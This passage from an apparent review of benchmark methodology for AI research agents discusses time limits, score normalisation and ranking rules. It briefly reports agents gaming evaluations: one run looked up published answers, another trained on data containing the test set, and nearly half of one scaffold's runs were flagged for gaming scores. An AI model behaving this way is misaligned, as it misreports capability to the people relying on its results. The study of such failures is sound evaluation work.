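| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | **14.7** | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |

A one-hour benchmark would have ranked both GPT models above both Claude models. At the full limit, Fable is first by a wide margin, and Opus has caught up with Sol after trailing it by 12 points. Kendall's tau between the rankings of these four models at an eighth of the limit and at the full limit is zero.

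Noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. The last doubling of the time limit raised the Claude models' scores by an average of 5.8 points more than the GPT models' scores (95% interval 2.4 to 9.6). The filter that Cole and colleagues used to select hard tasks could explain part of the reversal. If they ran the filtering trials at the full time limit, they will have removed tasks on which Astra does well with plenty of time, which would have lowered its score most at the full limit.

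The models also use their time differently. Astra and Sol keep working until the time limit and run slow commands in the background while they do other work. Cole and colleagues find that this helps when time is short. The Claude models usually stop before the limit, and in their longer runs they spend about half the time waiting for commands to finish.

Fixing the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) instead of the hours would change which model wins on the same tasks. Astra scores higher than Fable at every token count that Astra's runs reach, but Fable wins by using far more tokens, 211 million per task against Astra's 89 million. Fable's full-length runs still cost less, at about $105 per attempt compared with $235 for Astra.

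Some changes of leader are less meaningful. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) ran ten open models on four Kaggle contests with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. On a contest about bank customers, MiniMax-M2.1 was best at 4 minutes and GPT-OSS 120B at 20, but their winning scores were 0.927 and 0.928. In 17 of the 40 combinations of model and contest, results got worse at least once with more time, which suggests a lot of noise. The 20-minute runs also had different instructions.

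Extra time probably helps most when an agent has to learn by trying things. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new versions of existing tasks and have to make them the right difficulty for another model, which they can check only by running that model. The agent Kimi K3 did best on tasks from AutomationBench when it had 45 minutes per task, but on tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science when it had 180 minutes. *Timely Machine* (2026), however, reports little benefit from longer limits on machine-learning tasks, because the first few rounds of code often determined the result.

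### Agents that pace themselves

A time limit can affect an agent that never reaches it. Cole and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on an aircraft-design task 96 times with a limit of four hours and 48 times with a limit of eight. The runs with the eight-hour limit scored 14.3 points higher, even though 38 of them finished within four hours. Opus reads the deadline early and plans its work to fit. GLM-5.3 didn't plan around its limit. It worked on the same task for about 1.6 hours whether the limit was eight or 16 hours, and its score didn't change.

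A common way to save money is to run an agent once for a long time and grade copies of its work from earlier hours. These grades may differ from those of shorter runs if the agent paces itself to the time allowed. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), an agent called Malena had noticeably different scores at the same hour depending on how much time it had in total. Cole and colleagues found almost no difference on two other tasks between half-length runs and full-length runs at the halfway point. Copies are probably fine for seeing whether an agent is still improving, but for ranking agents at a two-hour limit, it is safer to run them with that limit.

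Other agents stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents with several days for a research project each stopped with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The same paper notes that on PostTrainBench, a benchmark of training language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the deadline. Results from agents that get such prompts aren't directly comparable with results from agents that don't.

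On PaperBench, changing the scaffold changed which model came first. Starace and colleagues gave agents up to 12 hours per paper. With a scaffold that let models end their own runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%, and most models other than Claude often quit early. With one that removed this option and told models to work in small steps, o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The new instructions may have mattered as much as the extra working time, since Claude did worse with them. Starace and colleagues suspect that Claude would have stayed ahead if they had stopped the models from quitting without changing the instructions.

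### Agents and people

The time limit can also decide whether agents appear to be better than human researchers. Starace and colleagues compared o1 with eight people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning, on four of the PaperBench papers. o1 led in the early hours but hardly improved after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours of work. On three of the papers, they scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. A comparison at PaperBench's usual 12 hours would have favoured o1.

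The human scores are somewhat inflated because three people attempted each paper and only the best of the three continued after the first week, whereas o1's score is an average over its runs. But this selection can't explain why o1 stopped improving.

Starace and colleagues note that RE-Bench had found the same pattern in 2024. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review from September 2026, found no later results for either comparison, so nobody has published where the crossover now lies on these tasks. It has probably moved, because the strongest models on OWE-Bench were still gaining between 4 and 11 points from the last doubling of the time limit, several hours into their work, whereas o1 plateaued after one hour.

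### Tasks that don't fit the limit

A short time limit also keeps some tasks out of a suite. An agent needs time for several experiments, so each training run must take only a small part of the limit. If training takes eight hours, an agent can test three ideas in a day but can't finish testing even one in five hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that on the heavier MLE-bench contests, an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only about one to 20 solutions a day.

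In MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues allowed five hours and 50 steps per attempt, but had to double both for the rainfall prediction task because its baseline took longer to train. With the same limits for all seven tasks, they would have had to shrink that task or drop it. If curators drop such tasks, the remaining problems suit quick trial and error, and the suite favours agents that are good at it.

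Difficulty ratings based on human working time don't measure how long a task takes to run. MLE-bench's ratings exclude training time, and one of its 22 low-difficulty contests, on detecting melanoma, has 116 gigabytes of data, almost three-quarters of the total for all 22. Cutting the time limit for these contests because they are rated as easy could make the melanoma contest much harder.

Setting a separate time limit for each task, as OWE-Bench does, lets a suite include slow tasks but leaves time for fewer tasks overall. One pass through OWE-Bench's 26 tasks takes up to 257 hours per agent, enough time for 128 tasks at two hours each. With that many tasks, a curator could measure how agents rank at two hours much more precisely, but OWE-Bench's results suggest that this ranking may differ from the one after a full day's work.

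## Putting different tasks' scores on one scale

A varied suite produces results in different units. One task might produce an image classifier with a 4% error rate, another a program that runs ten times as fast as before, and a third a language model with a loss of 3.4. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The average of these numbers is meaningless because two improve by going down and one by going up, and their sizes depend on arbitrary units. Writing the error rate as 4 instead of 0.04 would multiply that task's influence on the average by 100.

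Evaluators therefore convert each raw result into a *normalised score* on a scale shared by all the tasks. Most conversions use two known results, or *anchors*, such as a simple starting solution that scores 0 and a good human solution that scores 1. Medals and pass marks are also conversions, but they have only a few possible values.

The conversion to a common scale determines how much each task counts, even if the final average weights every task equally. If two agents' converted scores differ by 0.1 on one task and by 2.0 on another, the second task affects the gap between their averages 20 times as much.

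### Linear scores

The simplest conversion is a straight line between the anchors:

score = (result − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

The baseline is usually the solution the agent starts from, and the reference is a strong human or published result. If the baseline classifier is 90% accurate and the reference is 95% accurate, an agent that reaches 94% scores 0.8. The formula also works when lower is better, because the signs cancel.

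Each extra unit of raw result adds 1/(reference − baseline) to the score, so a task has more weight when its baseline and reference are close together. With a reference of 91%, the same agent would score 4.0, and this one task could outweigh several others.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) measured how uneven the weights can get by rescoring published runs on ALE-Bench, a suite of 40 optimisation programming contests. The baseline was a bottom-quartile contestant and the reference was the median contestant. The top two tasks (5% of the suite) supplied 79% of the linear score. On one problem, the raw contest scores span four orders of magnitude.

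Some curators cap the score to prevent this. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 tasks on tuning hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). It uses the linear formula but keeps each score between −1 and 1, because on some tasks the reference is only slightly better than the baseline. It also reports a simpler measure, the result as a percentage of the reference. Of the 15 agents and tuning methods tested, Kimi-2.6 ranks third on the simpler measure but seventh on the capped linear score.

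Kimi scored −1 on both graph-learning tasks, which lowered its linear average by 0.067. If it had scored zero on those two tasks, it would have ranked third on this measure as well. Such failures barely lower the percentage score, because it doesn't subtract the baseline. For example, an agent that left the 90% classifier unchanged would score 95% of the reference.

A floor at 0 penalizes bad results less than a floor at −1. MLRC-Bench has no floor, and raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −94.7 on the unlearning task to 0 would lift its average from −5.2 to 8.3. But a floor at 0 gives an agent that ruins the starting solution the same score as one that leaves it unchanged.

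FML-bench (Zou et al.) divides each improvement by the metric's theoretical range, such as 0 to 1 for accuracy, so it doesn't need a reference score. This limits how much any one task can affect the overall score, but tasks with a good baseline add very little to it. Going from 0.95 to 0.97 adds 0.02, even if that is a remarkable result, while going from 0.40 to 0.80 adds 0.40.

### Log-ratios

Dong and colleagues recommend a different formula for quantities like runtime:

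score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

If the reference solution makes a program four times as fast, an agent that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5 and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The linear formula would give them 0.33 and 5.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. First, the score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio x of the result to the baseline. Second, successive improvements should add up, so doubling the speed twice should score twice as much as doubling it once. If f(x) is the score, this means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of log x. Dividing by log(reference / baseline) sets the multiple so that the reference scores 1.

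The log-ratio has the practical benefit of giving the same score for runtimes and speedups. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, the reference version takes 25 and the agent's takes 10. The linear score is 1.2 if the evaluator uses seconds and 3.0 with speedups (1×, 4× and 10×), while the log-ratio is 1.66 in both cases.

The formula still breaks down when the reference barely beats the baseline. SWE-fficiency, in which agents speed up existing software, has a task where the expert's version is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed would score almost 700. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task would hold a third of the whole benchmark's score. They therefore set a floor at the baseline and clip the score at three times the reference's gap:

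clipped score = min(3, max(0, log-ratio))

If each task's score is clipped at 3, no single task can add more than 3/n to the average over n tasks. The limit of 3 is a convention, and it hardly mattered on ALE-Bench, where only 4% of runs reached it.

The table shows how well the ranking from each conversion agrees with the ranking by contest rating, measured with Kendall's tau. The last column shows how well the rankings from two random halves of the tasks agree with each other.

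| Conversion on ALE-Bench | Contest rating, 46 models up to 2025 | Contest rating, 95 later models | Two halves of the tasks, later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Log-ratio | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Linear, no credit above the reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Percentile among the earlier models | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Pass mark at the median contestant | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
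| Pass mark at the contest winner | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The log-ratio spreads the weight across tasks much more evenly than the linear score, and the top 5% of tasks contribute only 11% of the total. Even so, the linear ranking is almost as stable between halves, perhaps because the same models do well on most of these contests. But the linear score could not statistically separate any of the ten best later models, while the log-ratio split them into three groups.

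A log-ratio needs a positive quantity with a natural zero, and many machine-learning metrics don't have one. If the baseline accuracy is 90%, the reference is 95% and the agent reaches 99%, the log-ratio is 1.8 when calculated from accuracy and 3.3 when calculated from the error rate. Dong and colleagues therefore use the linear formula for Kaggle metrics, with the same floor and clip. On MLE-bench, though, this score separated the leading agents less clearly than medals did, which they attribute to extreme values in some Kaggle metrics.

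Adding a constant to a quantity to make it positive also changes how much each task counts in the average. *OR-License* (2026), an operations research benchmark, scores agents by the ratio of their result to an expert's. Investment returns can be negative, so on two tasks it compares 1 plus the return instead. An agent that earns 5% where the expert earns 10% then scores 1.05/1.10, or 95%, although it made half the profit. The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between them almost disappear, so these two tasks have little effect on how the agents' averages compare.

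### Distance from a perfect result

In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues measure how close a result is to the best possible one. They first transform each raw result s:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − optimum|

They then apply the linear formula to the transformed values, with the worst run by any agent as the baseline and the best published result as the reference:

score = (φ(result) − φ(worst run)) / (φ(best published) − φ(worst run))

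The optimum for accuracy is 1, so an accuracy of 0.90 is 0.1 away from it and φ is 1. At 0.99 the distance is 0.01 and φ is 2, and at 0.999 φ is 3. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore counts as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999, because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors. A linear score would give the first step ten times as much credit. For an error or a runtime, where the optimum is 0, the result is the same as a log-ratio with the worst run as its baseline.

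The transform gives a perfect result an infinite score, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This happened on two of the 20 tasks when Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA_2 on AIRS-Bench. On a coreference task (working out what a pronoun refers to), its best run got every answer right after downloading extra training data that turned out to contain the test set. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, one run scored 100% by looking up the published answers. That run makes AIRA_2's average normalised score on FinQA infinite, even though its average accuracy over all runs was 67%, below the published best of 78%. An average over all 20 tasks would also be infinite, whatever the scores on the other 18.

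Less extreme results can mislead too. If 2% of a test set's labels are wrong, a perfect method would score about 98%, and anything above that comes from luck or from knowing the wrong labels. The transform gives more and more credit for gains in this range.

The other anchor is the worst run by any agent, so every agent's score depends on it. On a task about the heat capacity of molecules, AIRA_2's best run had an error of 0.0193 and an older agent's best run had an error of 0.0306. The second error is almost 60% larger, yet the normalised scores are 100.8 and 96.4, where 100 is the published best. These figures imply that the worst run on record had an error of around 800. If the worst error had been 0.1, the scores would have been about 105 and 76, and the gap would have been almost seven times as large.

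A traffic forecasting task has the same problem. The best published error is 0.622. AIRA_2's best error was 472 billion, but it still scored 18.8 because another run's error was hundreds of times larger.

The published best results in the formula are fixed as of the benchmark's release, but the worst runs can change whenever someone tests a new agent. Results from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same worst runs. *AI Research Preference Models* reports average scores of 0.684, 0.711 and 0.729 for three versions of an agent, compared with 0.40 for the best agent in the original AIRS-Bench paper.

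Evaluators also have to decide how to score failed runs. In AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues give them 0, the same as the worst valid run. Only 55% of their agents' submissions were valid, so a large part of an AIRS-Bench score reflects whether the agent submitted anything usable. In TML-bench, Pinchuk takes the median of each model's first five successful runs, so failures don't affect the score.

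### The MLS-Bench curve

Lyu and colleagues calculate MLS-Bench scores on a scale from 0 to 1 before multiplying them by 100. The worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. If the metric has a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy, the formula is a power curve:

score = ((result − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

γ = log 0.5 / log((best − worst) / (limit − worst))

The exponent γ varies by task so that the best existing method always scores 0.5. As a result, an agent halfway between the worst and best existing methods can earn most of the best method's score on one task and almost none of it on another. If the worst method has an accuracy of 80% and the best has 82%, γ is 0.3 and an agent at 81% scores 0.41. If the best has 98% instead, γ is 6.6 and an agent at 89% scores 0.005.

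For metrics without a limit, Lyu and colleagues use an S-shaped function. If r is the linear score with the same anchors, it simplifies to

score = (3^r − 1) / (3^r + 1)

An agent scores 0.5 if it matches the best existing method (r = 1), 0.8 if its improvement over the worst method is twice as large as the best method's, and 0.93 if it is three times as large. No single task can dominate the average, but very large improvements are hard to tell apart.

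*JANUS* (2026), which tests a research agent on the 30-task subset, gives the same formulas with a floor at 0. The power curve needs this floor because a negative number raised to a fractional power is usually not a real number.

Lyu and colleagues combine the scores from a task's different settings with a geometric mean (the cube root of the product, for three settings), which rewards methods that work in every setting. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.33, compared with an ordinary average of 0.43, and a zero in any setting makes the whole task's score zero. The geometric mean also helps explain why the best existing methods average 42.6 across the research areas instead of 50, because the best method often differs between settings.

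Unlike the AIRS-Bench score, this one doesn't depend on the other agents. Both anchors come from existing methods that Lyu and colleagues ran themselves.

### Percentiles

Percentiles need no anchors. If an agent would have come in place R among N entries,

percentile = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

so 101st place among 1,001 entries is the 90th percentile. Switching from runtimes to speedups, or from accuracies to error rates, changes nothing, because only the order matters.

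Percentile ranks also hide the size of an improvement. If half the entrants have nearly identical results, a tiny gain can lift an agent by 50 percentile points, while an agent in first place can't score higher however much it improves. After 24 hours, AIRA_2 was already at the 100th percentile in every run on four of the 30 MLE-bench contests that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used, so further improvement on those four could not raise its score.

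Unlike the leaderboard of a finished Kaggle contest, a pool of agents can change. When Dong and colleagues added or removed models from the pool on ALE-Bench, up to a third of the pairs of models switched order. Pinchuk's scores have a similar weakness. On each contest and time limit, the best of the ten models gets 1 and the worst gets 0, with the rest in proportion between them. If all ten are almost equally good, this stretches random differences across the whole scale, and if one is terrible, the other nine all score close to 1.

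*InnoGym* (2025) rejects rank-based scores because they can't show how much an agent has improved on the best known solution. Three of its 18 tasks came from contests that score by rank. For these, it uses the best and worst results on the public leaderboard as fixed anchors and places new results between them on a logarithmic scale.

### Two agents whose order depends on the conversion

In this invented example, B is better on two tasks and A is far better on the third.

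| Task | Baseline | Reference | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a classifier | 10% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Loss of a language model | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Speedup of a program | 1× | 4× | 10× | 2× |

The next table gives each agent's scores in the same order (error rate, loss, speedup), with the higher average in bold.

| Conversion | Scores, A | Average, A | Scores, B | Average, B |
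|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40, 0.40, 3.00 | **1.27** | 1.20, 1.20, 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Log-ratio | 0.32, 0.38, 1.66 | 0.79 | 1.32, 1.22, 0.50 | **1.01** |
| AIRS-Bench, with a bad third agent | 0.84, 0.93, 1.66 | **1.14** | 1.08, 1.03, 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MLS-Bench | 0.20, 0.37, 0.93 | **0.50** | 0.60, 0.53, 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Percentile among four others | 25, 25, 75 | 42 | 75, 75, 25 | **58** |
| Percentile among eight others | 13, 13, 88 | **38** | 38, 38, 13 | 29 |

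With linear scores, A ranks first because its lead of 2.67 on the speedup task outweighs B's leads of 0.80 on each of the other tasks. If the evaluator used runtimes instead of speedups, A's lead on that task would shrink to 0.53 and B would rank first, by 1.02 to 0.67. With the log-ratio, B ranks first either way.

The AIRS-Bench score equals the log-ratio here if the worst runs on record match the baselines and the third task uses runtimes. But the scores change if a third agent is added whose classifier gets 90% of the images wrong and whose language model has a loss of 11, roughly that of an untrained model. These become the worst results on record, which shrinks B's lead over A from 1.00 to 0.24 on the error rate and from 0.83 to 0.10 on the loss. The speed scores stay the same, so A moves into first place even though neither A's nor B's results have changed.

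In the MLS-Bench row, the baseline counts as the worst existing method and the reference as the best, and the limit is 0 for both the error rate and the loss. A wins narrowly because beating the reference on those two tasks adds little to B's score.

With percentiles, suppose B beats three of four other agents on the error rate and the loss but only one on speed, while A beats one of the four on the error rate and the loss and three on speed. Four new agents are then added that beat both A and B on the first two tasks and fall below A but above B on speed. They lower B's average percentile more than A's, which moves A ahead of B.

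No row contains a mistake, so these three tasks can't show which agent is better unless evaluators also judge how much a tenfold speedup is worth. Evaluators can check whether a published comparison has this problem by recomputing it with a second reasonable conversion. They need the raw results to do this, and a table of normalised scores is often not enough.

### Which anchors to freeze

Dong and colleagues recommend freezing the baseline and the reference and publishing the date of the freeze. New agents then can't change old agents' scores, and two versions of a benchmark can share a scale. When they split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, they could link the halves by running only three reference agents on both. This came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy they got by rerunning every old model.

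The worst run by any agent is a poor choice for the bottom of the scale, though freezing its score would at least keep the scale from shifting as new runs are added. A simple fixed solution, such as always predicting the average, would be better. The theoretical limit, any floor or clipping rule, and the score for a failed run also need to be set in advance, because each can change how agents rank.

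Runtimes are an exception because they depend on the hardware. For these, Dong and colleagues freeze the baseline and reference programs instead of their times, and rerun both on the machine that runs the agents' solutions.

A frozen reference becomes weaker relative to agents as they improve. If many runs reach the clip, Dong and colleagues advise replacing the reference instead of raising the clip. The new reference starts a new scale, so old agents must be rescored, which again requires their raw results.

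Clipping scores doesn't fix a task whose reference solution barely beats the baseline. On the SWE-fficiency task with an expert speedup of 1.001, an agent reaches the maximum score of 3 at a speedup of 1.001³, or about 1.003. Random variation in running time could therefore earn it a 3 if its program ran 0.3% faster that day, or a 0 if it ran slightly slower. The task would no longer dominate the average, but it would mostly add noise.

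Such tasks are better left out. For their analysis, Dong and colleagues kept the 430 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks with an expert speedup of at least 1.2. At that minimum, an agent has to make the program 1.73 times as fast to reach the clip. They advise fixing the minimum margin in advance. A curator who chose it after seeing the results could drop the tasks on which a favoured agent did badly.

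## Combining task scores into one ranking

Once every task's result is on a common scale, evaluators need a rule for combining each agent's scores into one number. The usual rule is to take the mean. Other rules limit the effect of extreme scores or ignore the size of the differences between scores, and they can rank the same agents differently.

In the invented example below, a score of 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches a strong human solution. Agent A is far better than the human solution on task 1 and mediocre elsewhere. Agent B scores about the same on every task. Agent C does well on three tasks and almost fails the other two. The lower rows show nine ways to combine the scores, with the winner under each in bold.

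| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Task 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Task 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Task 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Task 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | **0.98** | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Geometric mean | **0.68** | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.57 | **0.64** | 0.21 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | **0.63** | 0.53 |
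| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.2 | **1.8** | 2.0 |
| Elo rating (average 0) | −47 | **+47** | 0 |
| Tasks within a factor of 1.5 of the best | 60% | **80%** | 40% |
| Tasks within a factor of 2 of the best | **100%** | 80% | 40% |

### Three kinds of mean

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. The harmonic mean uses reciprocals:

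harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

An exceptionally high score affects the arithmetic mean most. If A had scored 30 on task 1 instead of 3, its arithmetic mean would rise from 0.98 to 6.38, its geometric mean from 0.68 to 1.08 and its harmonic mean from 0.57 to 0.59. An exceptionally low score affects the harmonic mean most. If B had scored 0.001 on task 5 instead of 0.7, its arithmetic mean would drop from 0.64 to 0.50, its geometric mean to 0.17 and its harmonic mean to 0.005.

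The harmonic mean makes sense for speedups. Suppose two programs take 100 seconds each, and an agent makes one ten times as fast but doesn't improve the other. The total time falls from 200 seconds to 110, so the pair runs 1.8 times as fast. The harmonic mean of 10 and 1 is also 1.8, whereas the arithmetic mean is 5.5.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. Its main score is the average share of running time saved, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 67.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 59.4%. On the geometric mean of speedups, Opus is narrowly ahead, 3.94 to 3.83. Opus got no credit on three tasks because the provider's safety system stopped its runs, so it must have had larger speedups on other tasks. Raising a speedup from 10 to 20 saves only another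 5% of the original running time, but it increases the geometric mean as much as raising one from 1 to 2.

An advantage of the geometric mean is that the choice of reference can't change the ranking. Liu and colleagues note that dividing every agent's speedup on a task by the same number leaves the order of the geometric means unchanged. With an arithmetic or harmonic mean, this division changes how much the task counts.

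They give an example from an earlier version of the benchmark with 12 agents. On one task, the best agent made the program 89 times as fast, and Kimi K3 failed. When they divided all speedups by the best agent's and took the harmonic mean, that one failure made up 59% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate Kimi K3's score. Kimi K3 ranked last, below Hy3, although it had reduced running time by 19.0% on average, compared with 9.8% for Hy3.

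A geometric mean only works with scores above zero, so Liu and colleagues count a failure as a speedup of 1. Scores that measure improvement over a baseline have no natural equivalent, because a result that doesn't improve on the baseline scores zero.

### A harmonic mean with many failures

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmonic mean to combine scores from 498 tasks on speeding up existing software. Each task's score is the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. If the agent's changes break the program's tests, the task is scored as if the agent had left the program unchanged.

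As a result, some failures sharply lower the overall score. Where the expert made the program 100 times as fast, a failed attempt scores 0.01 and adds 100 to the sum of reciprocals, as much as 100 tasks on which the agent matches the expert. Ma and colleagues set a minimum score of 0.001 per task so that near-zero scores don't dominate. But an agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the remaining one would still score only 0.33 overall.

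Dong and colleagues rescored seven models' runs on this benchmark. The official score, a harmonic mean, put all seven in one *tier*, a group of agents that a benchmark cannot tell apart statistically. Arithmetic averages of three other scores, one of which was whether the agent matched the expert, split the same models into four or five tiers. Dong and colleagues attribute the official score's failure to separate the models to failed tasks dominating it.

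The three alternatives to the official score leave out 68 tasks with an expert speedup below 1.2. This is unlikely to explain the difference, because failing one of those tasks lowers the harmonic mean only slightly. The official score is a reasonable estimate of how long someone would wait for all the programs to finish if the expert versions all took the same time. But a few very slow programs can determine that total, so it is a poor measure of which model is better at optimisation.

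### Different rules within and across tasks

In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues use an arithmetic mean across tasks but a geometric mean across the settings within a task, so that a method can't make up for failing in one setting by doing especially well in another. This suits a benchmark of general methods, which should work on more than one dataset.

The argument doesn't carry over to separate tasks. An agent that invents a better optimiser and fails at robot control has still invented a better optimiser. A geometric mean would also give an agent an overall score of zero if it scored zero on just one of the 140 tasks.

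### The median and the interquartile mean

The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two if the number of tasks is even. It can stay the same even when some scores change a lot. C has the highest median in the table, 0.70, and would have the same median if it scored 0 or 0.6 on tasks 4 and 5 instead of 0.1.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticise the median for this reason, and the arithmetic mean because a few tasks can dominate it. On a suite of 55 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, James Bond. That score alone adds at least 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, as much as human-level play on 50 other games.

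They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five scores per agent, as in the table, it drops the lowest and the highest. B then comes first because the average still includes one of C's two very low scores.

The interquartile mean is also less noisy than the median. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then compared one of them with an imaginary version that scored 25% higher. Detecting the improvement reliably with the median took about 25 runs per game, or about 100 if the improvement was only 10%. With the interquartile mean, it took far fewer. But these comparisons cover only the noise from rerunning the same games, not the effect of choosing different ones.

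The interquartile mean is harder to justify for small suites. It discards the top and bottom quarters of runs, and with seven tasks and the same number of runs on each, each quarter contains almost two tasks' worth. If an agent is exceptional on the same task every time, the interquartile mean excludes all its results on that task.

### Averages that come from a few tasks

Evaluators can measure how much of an average score comes from a few tasks. In the table, task 1 accounts for 61% of A's total score, while no task accounts for more than 22% of B's.

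Moukpe and colleagues measured how much a few tasks contributed to the total score on DeltaML-Bench, where a task's score is the percentage improvement on a published result, or zero if there is none. They tested eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit. Depending on the combination, the five highest-scoring of the 48 tasks accounted for between 58.0% and 97.8% of the total improvement, compared with about 10% if all tasks had contributed equally. The results were most concentrated for GPT-5 with the standard scaffold and six-hour runs, and least concentrated for GPT-5 with ARG and 12-hour runs.

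The median score was zero for six of the eight combinations, so the median can't rank those six against each other. Every combination scored zero on some tasks, so under the geometric mean all eight tie at zero.

For Claude Sonnet 4 with 12-hour runs, the choice of rule determines which scaffold looks better:

| Claude Sonnet 4, two 12-hour runs per task | Standard scaffold | ARG |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 1.8% | **5.4%** |
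| Runs that improved on the published result | **22.9%** | 19.8% |
| Median improvement | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks on which it did better than the other | 12 | 12 |

The two scaffolds tied on the other 24 tasks. One task, summarising news articles, accounts for 63% of ARG's lead in average score. On that task, ARG improved on the published result by 110%, and the standard scaffold didn't improve on it.

The standard scaffold's success rate may be overstated. Moukpe and colleagues' checks flagged 47.9% of its runs for gaming the scoring, compared with none of ARG's.

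It matters less that a few tasks dominate the average if the agents score similarly on those tasks. If ARG and the standard scaffold had both improved the summarisation result by 110%, that task would have dominated both averages without affecting the gap between them. A headline comparison is therefore more useful if it reports how much of the gap comes from the few tasks that contribute most to it.

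### Ranks, pairwise wins and Elo ratings

To compute an average rank, evaluators rank the agents on each task and then average each agent's ranks. Changing A's score on task 1 from 3 to 30 has no effect, since A is already first. With three agents and five tasks, no single task can move an agent's average rank by more than 0.4. Average ranks are also useful when evaluators don't trust the conversion to a common scale, because any conversion that keeps the order within each task gives the same result.

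Pairwise wins are the number of tasks on which one agent does better than another. When each task has several runs, Agarwal and colleagues calculate a *probability of improvement*, the chance that one algorithm beats another in a single run on a randomly chosen task. They applied it to claimed improvements on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, and found that several had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older algorithm. Another, UCB-DrAC, had a 40% to 50% chance of beating the algorithm it was said to improve on. The measure treats an improvement of 1% on every task the same as one of 100%.

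Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn pairwise wins into a scale. An agent rated D points above another should win a share of their matches equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 100 points predicts winning 64% of the time. If each task counts as a match between every pair of agents, the ratings that best fit the table put B 47 points above C and C 47 points above A. When every agent attempts every task and there are no ties, the best-fitting ratings always give the same order as average ranks. Their main advantage is that evaluators can still calculate them when some agents have skipped some tasks.

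### Reversals caused by a third agent

With average ranks, as with percentiles, adding or removing an agent can reverse the order of two others even if their scores don't change. In the table, B is ahead of C, with an average rank of 1.8 to C's 2.0. But C beats B on tasks 1, 2 and 3 and loses on tasks 4 and 5, so if A is removed, C's average rank becomes 1.4 and B's 1.6. The Elo ratings also change, from a 47-point lead for B to a 70-point lead for C.

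The reversal happens because A's scores fall between B's and C's on tasks 4 and 5, so B is two places ahead of C on each, or four in total. C is one place ahead of B on each of the other three tasks, or three in total, because A is above or below both of them. Without A, every win is worth one place, and C has three wins to B's two.

The published MLS-Bench results contain a reversal of this kind. Ranking the five models in each of the 12 research areas gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average rank of 1.83 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.92. Removing GPT-5.4 puts Gemini ahead, with 1.58 to Claude's 1.75, because GPT-5.4 ranked below Claude and above Gemini in three areas and never the other way around. Claude and Gemini each rank above the other in six areas. In Lyu and colleagues' own ranking by arithmetic means, Claude leads with or without GPT-5.4.

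Replacing average ranks with pairwise comparisons, where the agent that wins more tasks is preferred, doesn't solve the problem, because the preferences may not give a ranking. In the table, B beats A on four of the five tasks, A beats C on three, and C beats B on three, so the preferences form a circle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such difficulties. The theorem is about elections, but tasks can take the place of voters and agents the place of candidates. With at least three agents, no rule can do all of the following:

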